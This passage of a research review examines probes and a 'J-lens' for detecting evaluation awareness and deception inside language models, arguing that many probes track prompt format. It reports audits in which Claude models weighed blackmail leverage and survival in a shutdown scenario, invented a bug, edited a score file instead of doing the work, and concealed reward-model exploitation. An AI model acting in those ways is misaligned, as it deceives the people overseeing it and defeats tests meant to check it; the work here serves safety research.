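Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed a direction for each layer from 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used it to separate real conversations from MASK questions in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The best layer in each model had an AUROC above 0.7, but the curves were uneven, and the Olmo models fell below chance at several layers. In Nemotron, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and roughly chance afterwards. Averaging over all tokens separated the prompts in the middle layers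 too, so the information was still present there, even though it was no longer readable along that direction at the last token.

The probe's scores were also only weakly related to ratings of how clearly the models' answers showed awareness of a test. Across prompts, the correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models random directions correlated more strongly. However, pushing the activations towards the evaluation side made the models mention testing more often. In the Olmo models, the two kinds of prompt were already separable before chat training, and chat training made the separation clearer.

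Such probes may be detecting the format of a prompt. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from casual requests. Devbunova then rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probes classified 94.3–94.6% of these as evaluations at every layer reported, from layer 8 to the last. They did not classify any conversation-style test prompts as evaluations.

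When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, the error on rewritten requests fell to 5–7%, again with little change across layers. This may not reflect awareness of being tested, because the probe could have learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. The conversational evaluation prompts all came from one dataset and the conversational requests from another, and Devbunova tested the probe on more prompts from the same datasets. The probe also classified none of the prompts from two real safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluations.

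In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models directly whether a text came from a test. Several of the better models dropped to about chance on Devbunova's four-way dataset, where Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell to 0.508 from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. Probes still had an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that models classified worse than chance. Measures of detection, behaviour and internal representation were mostly unrelated, with only one of 15 correlations significant. The probes' high AUROC therefore shows that the prompts differ inside the model, but not that the model can recognise a test.

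### Words that appear before an answer

The J-lens, which reads activations as words the model might say, doesn't need examples of tests or lies. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used it to audit Claude models. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" in the middle layers at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model doubted the scenario. Removing the directions for words of this kind made Sonnet 4.5 mention testing much less often and occasionally misbehave, so its recognition of the test influenced its behaviour.

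In other audits, the words accompanied deception that the model's text did not admit. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, the lens showed "panic" as it changed course and "fake" at the word "add". When it edited a score file instead of improving the system being scored, the lens showed "manipulation". When Opus 4.5 ignored false search results planted by an auditor, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at those results.

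In the first of these cases, "fake" describes the scenario, in the second the model's own claim, and in the third somebody else's text. "Fictional" also appears when Claude plays a character. The lens outputs a word, and a person has to work out from the transcript what it refers to, so counting such words can't by itself separate deception from awareness of a test.

Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. At the start of its answers, words such as "secretly" and "trick" often ranked among the top ten in the middle layers, while almost none did in a version without that training. In another model, trained to exploit the biases of its reward model (the system that scores answers during training) and to conceal this, "reward" and "bias" appeared even on unrelated questions, but they never appeared in the comparison model.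 Neither word appeared when the researchers applied the logit lens to the bias-exploiting model at the same positions.

These audits show that deceptive intentions can be readable before the output, but they don't establish the depth at which those intentions first become readable. The researchers looked mainly at depths from 0.38 to 0.92, where the lens is readable, so anything it detects will seem to appear in the middle of the model.

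A probe and the lens can also give different results for the same text. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python. "Python" became much stronger in the lens, but the output of a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly changed. In the opposite case, a sentence in the past tense shifted a tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. An evaluation probe might likewise respond to a multiple-choice format without "test" appearing in the lens, and the lens might show "test" because the prompt had mentioned a test.

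### What produces a peak in the middle?

Probes for truth and instructed lies peak at depths similar to those for concepts unrelated to honesty. Lad and colleagues' probes for word meaning, for example, also peaked in the middle layers. By then, attention has gathered information from the whole text, and the last layers have not yet turned it into a prediction. A peak there may show only that the middle layers are a good place to read most things that depend on context.

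One could check this by training a second probe on the same sentences, at the same token, to detect something unrelated to truth, such as whether a sentence is about travel or food. If both curves rise and fall together, the shape probably reflects the model's general processing. If truth becomes readable several layers after topic, the delay needs another explanation. Cao and colleagues used a length probe for a similar purpose in their study of refusal.

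Marks and Tegmark provide the best evidence that the curve partly reflects truth itself. Within one model, true and false statements separated at a later layer for compound statements than for simple ones, and the truth directions for plain and negated statements aligned only in later layers. A general build-up of abstract content would not obviously produce either pattern. But compound statements are longer, so some of the delay could come from combining information across more words.

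For deception, the dataset matters at least as much as depth. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests, moving from 0.20 to 0.66 of the way through the model changed a transferred probe's AUROC by at most 0.33, while switching the kind of lie at the same depth changed it by up to 0.71. They tested only two depths, so they can't confirm the peak that Boxo and colleagues found two thirds of the way through. A curve measured on instructed arguments also can't show where a model represents a lie of its own.

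The best layer for reading evaluation awareness varies from the first to nearly the last, and Devbunova's curves are flat over three quarters of the model. A probe that relies on the layout of a prompt would produce a flat curve, because a model can detect layout in its first few layers and keep that information to the end. To find where a model detects that it is being tested, researchers would need pairs of prompts with the same format and vocabulary, where only the meaning shows which one is a test.
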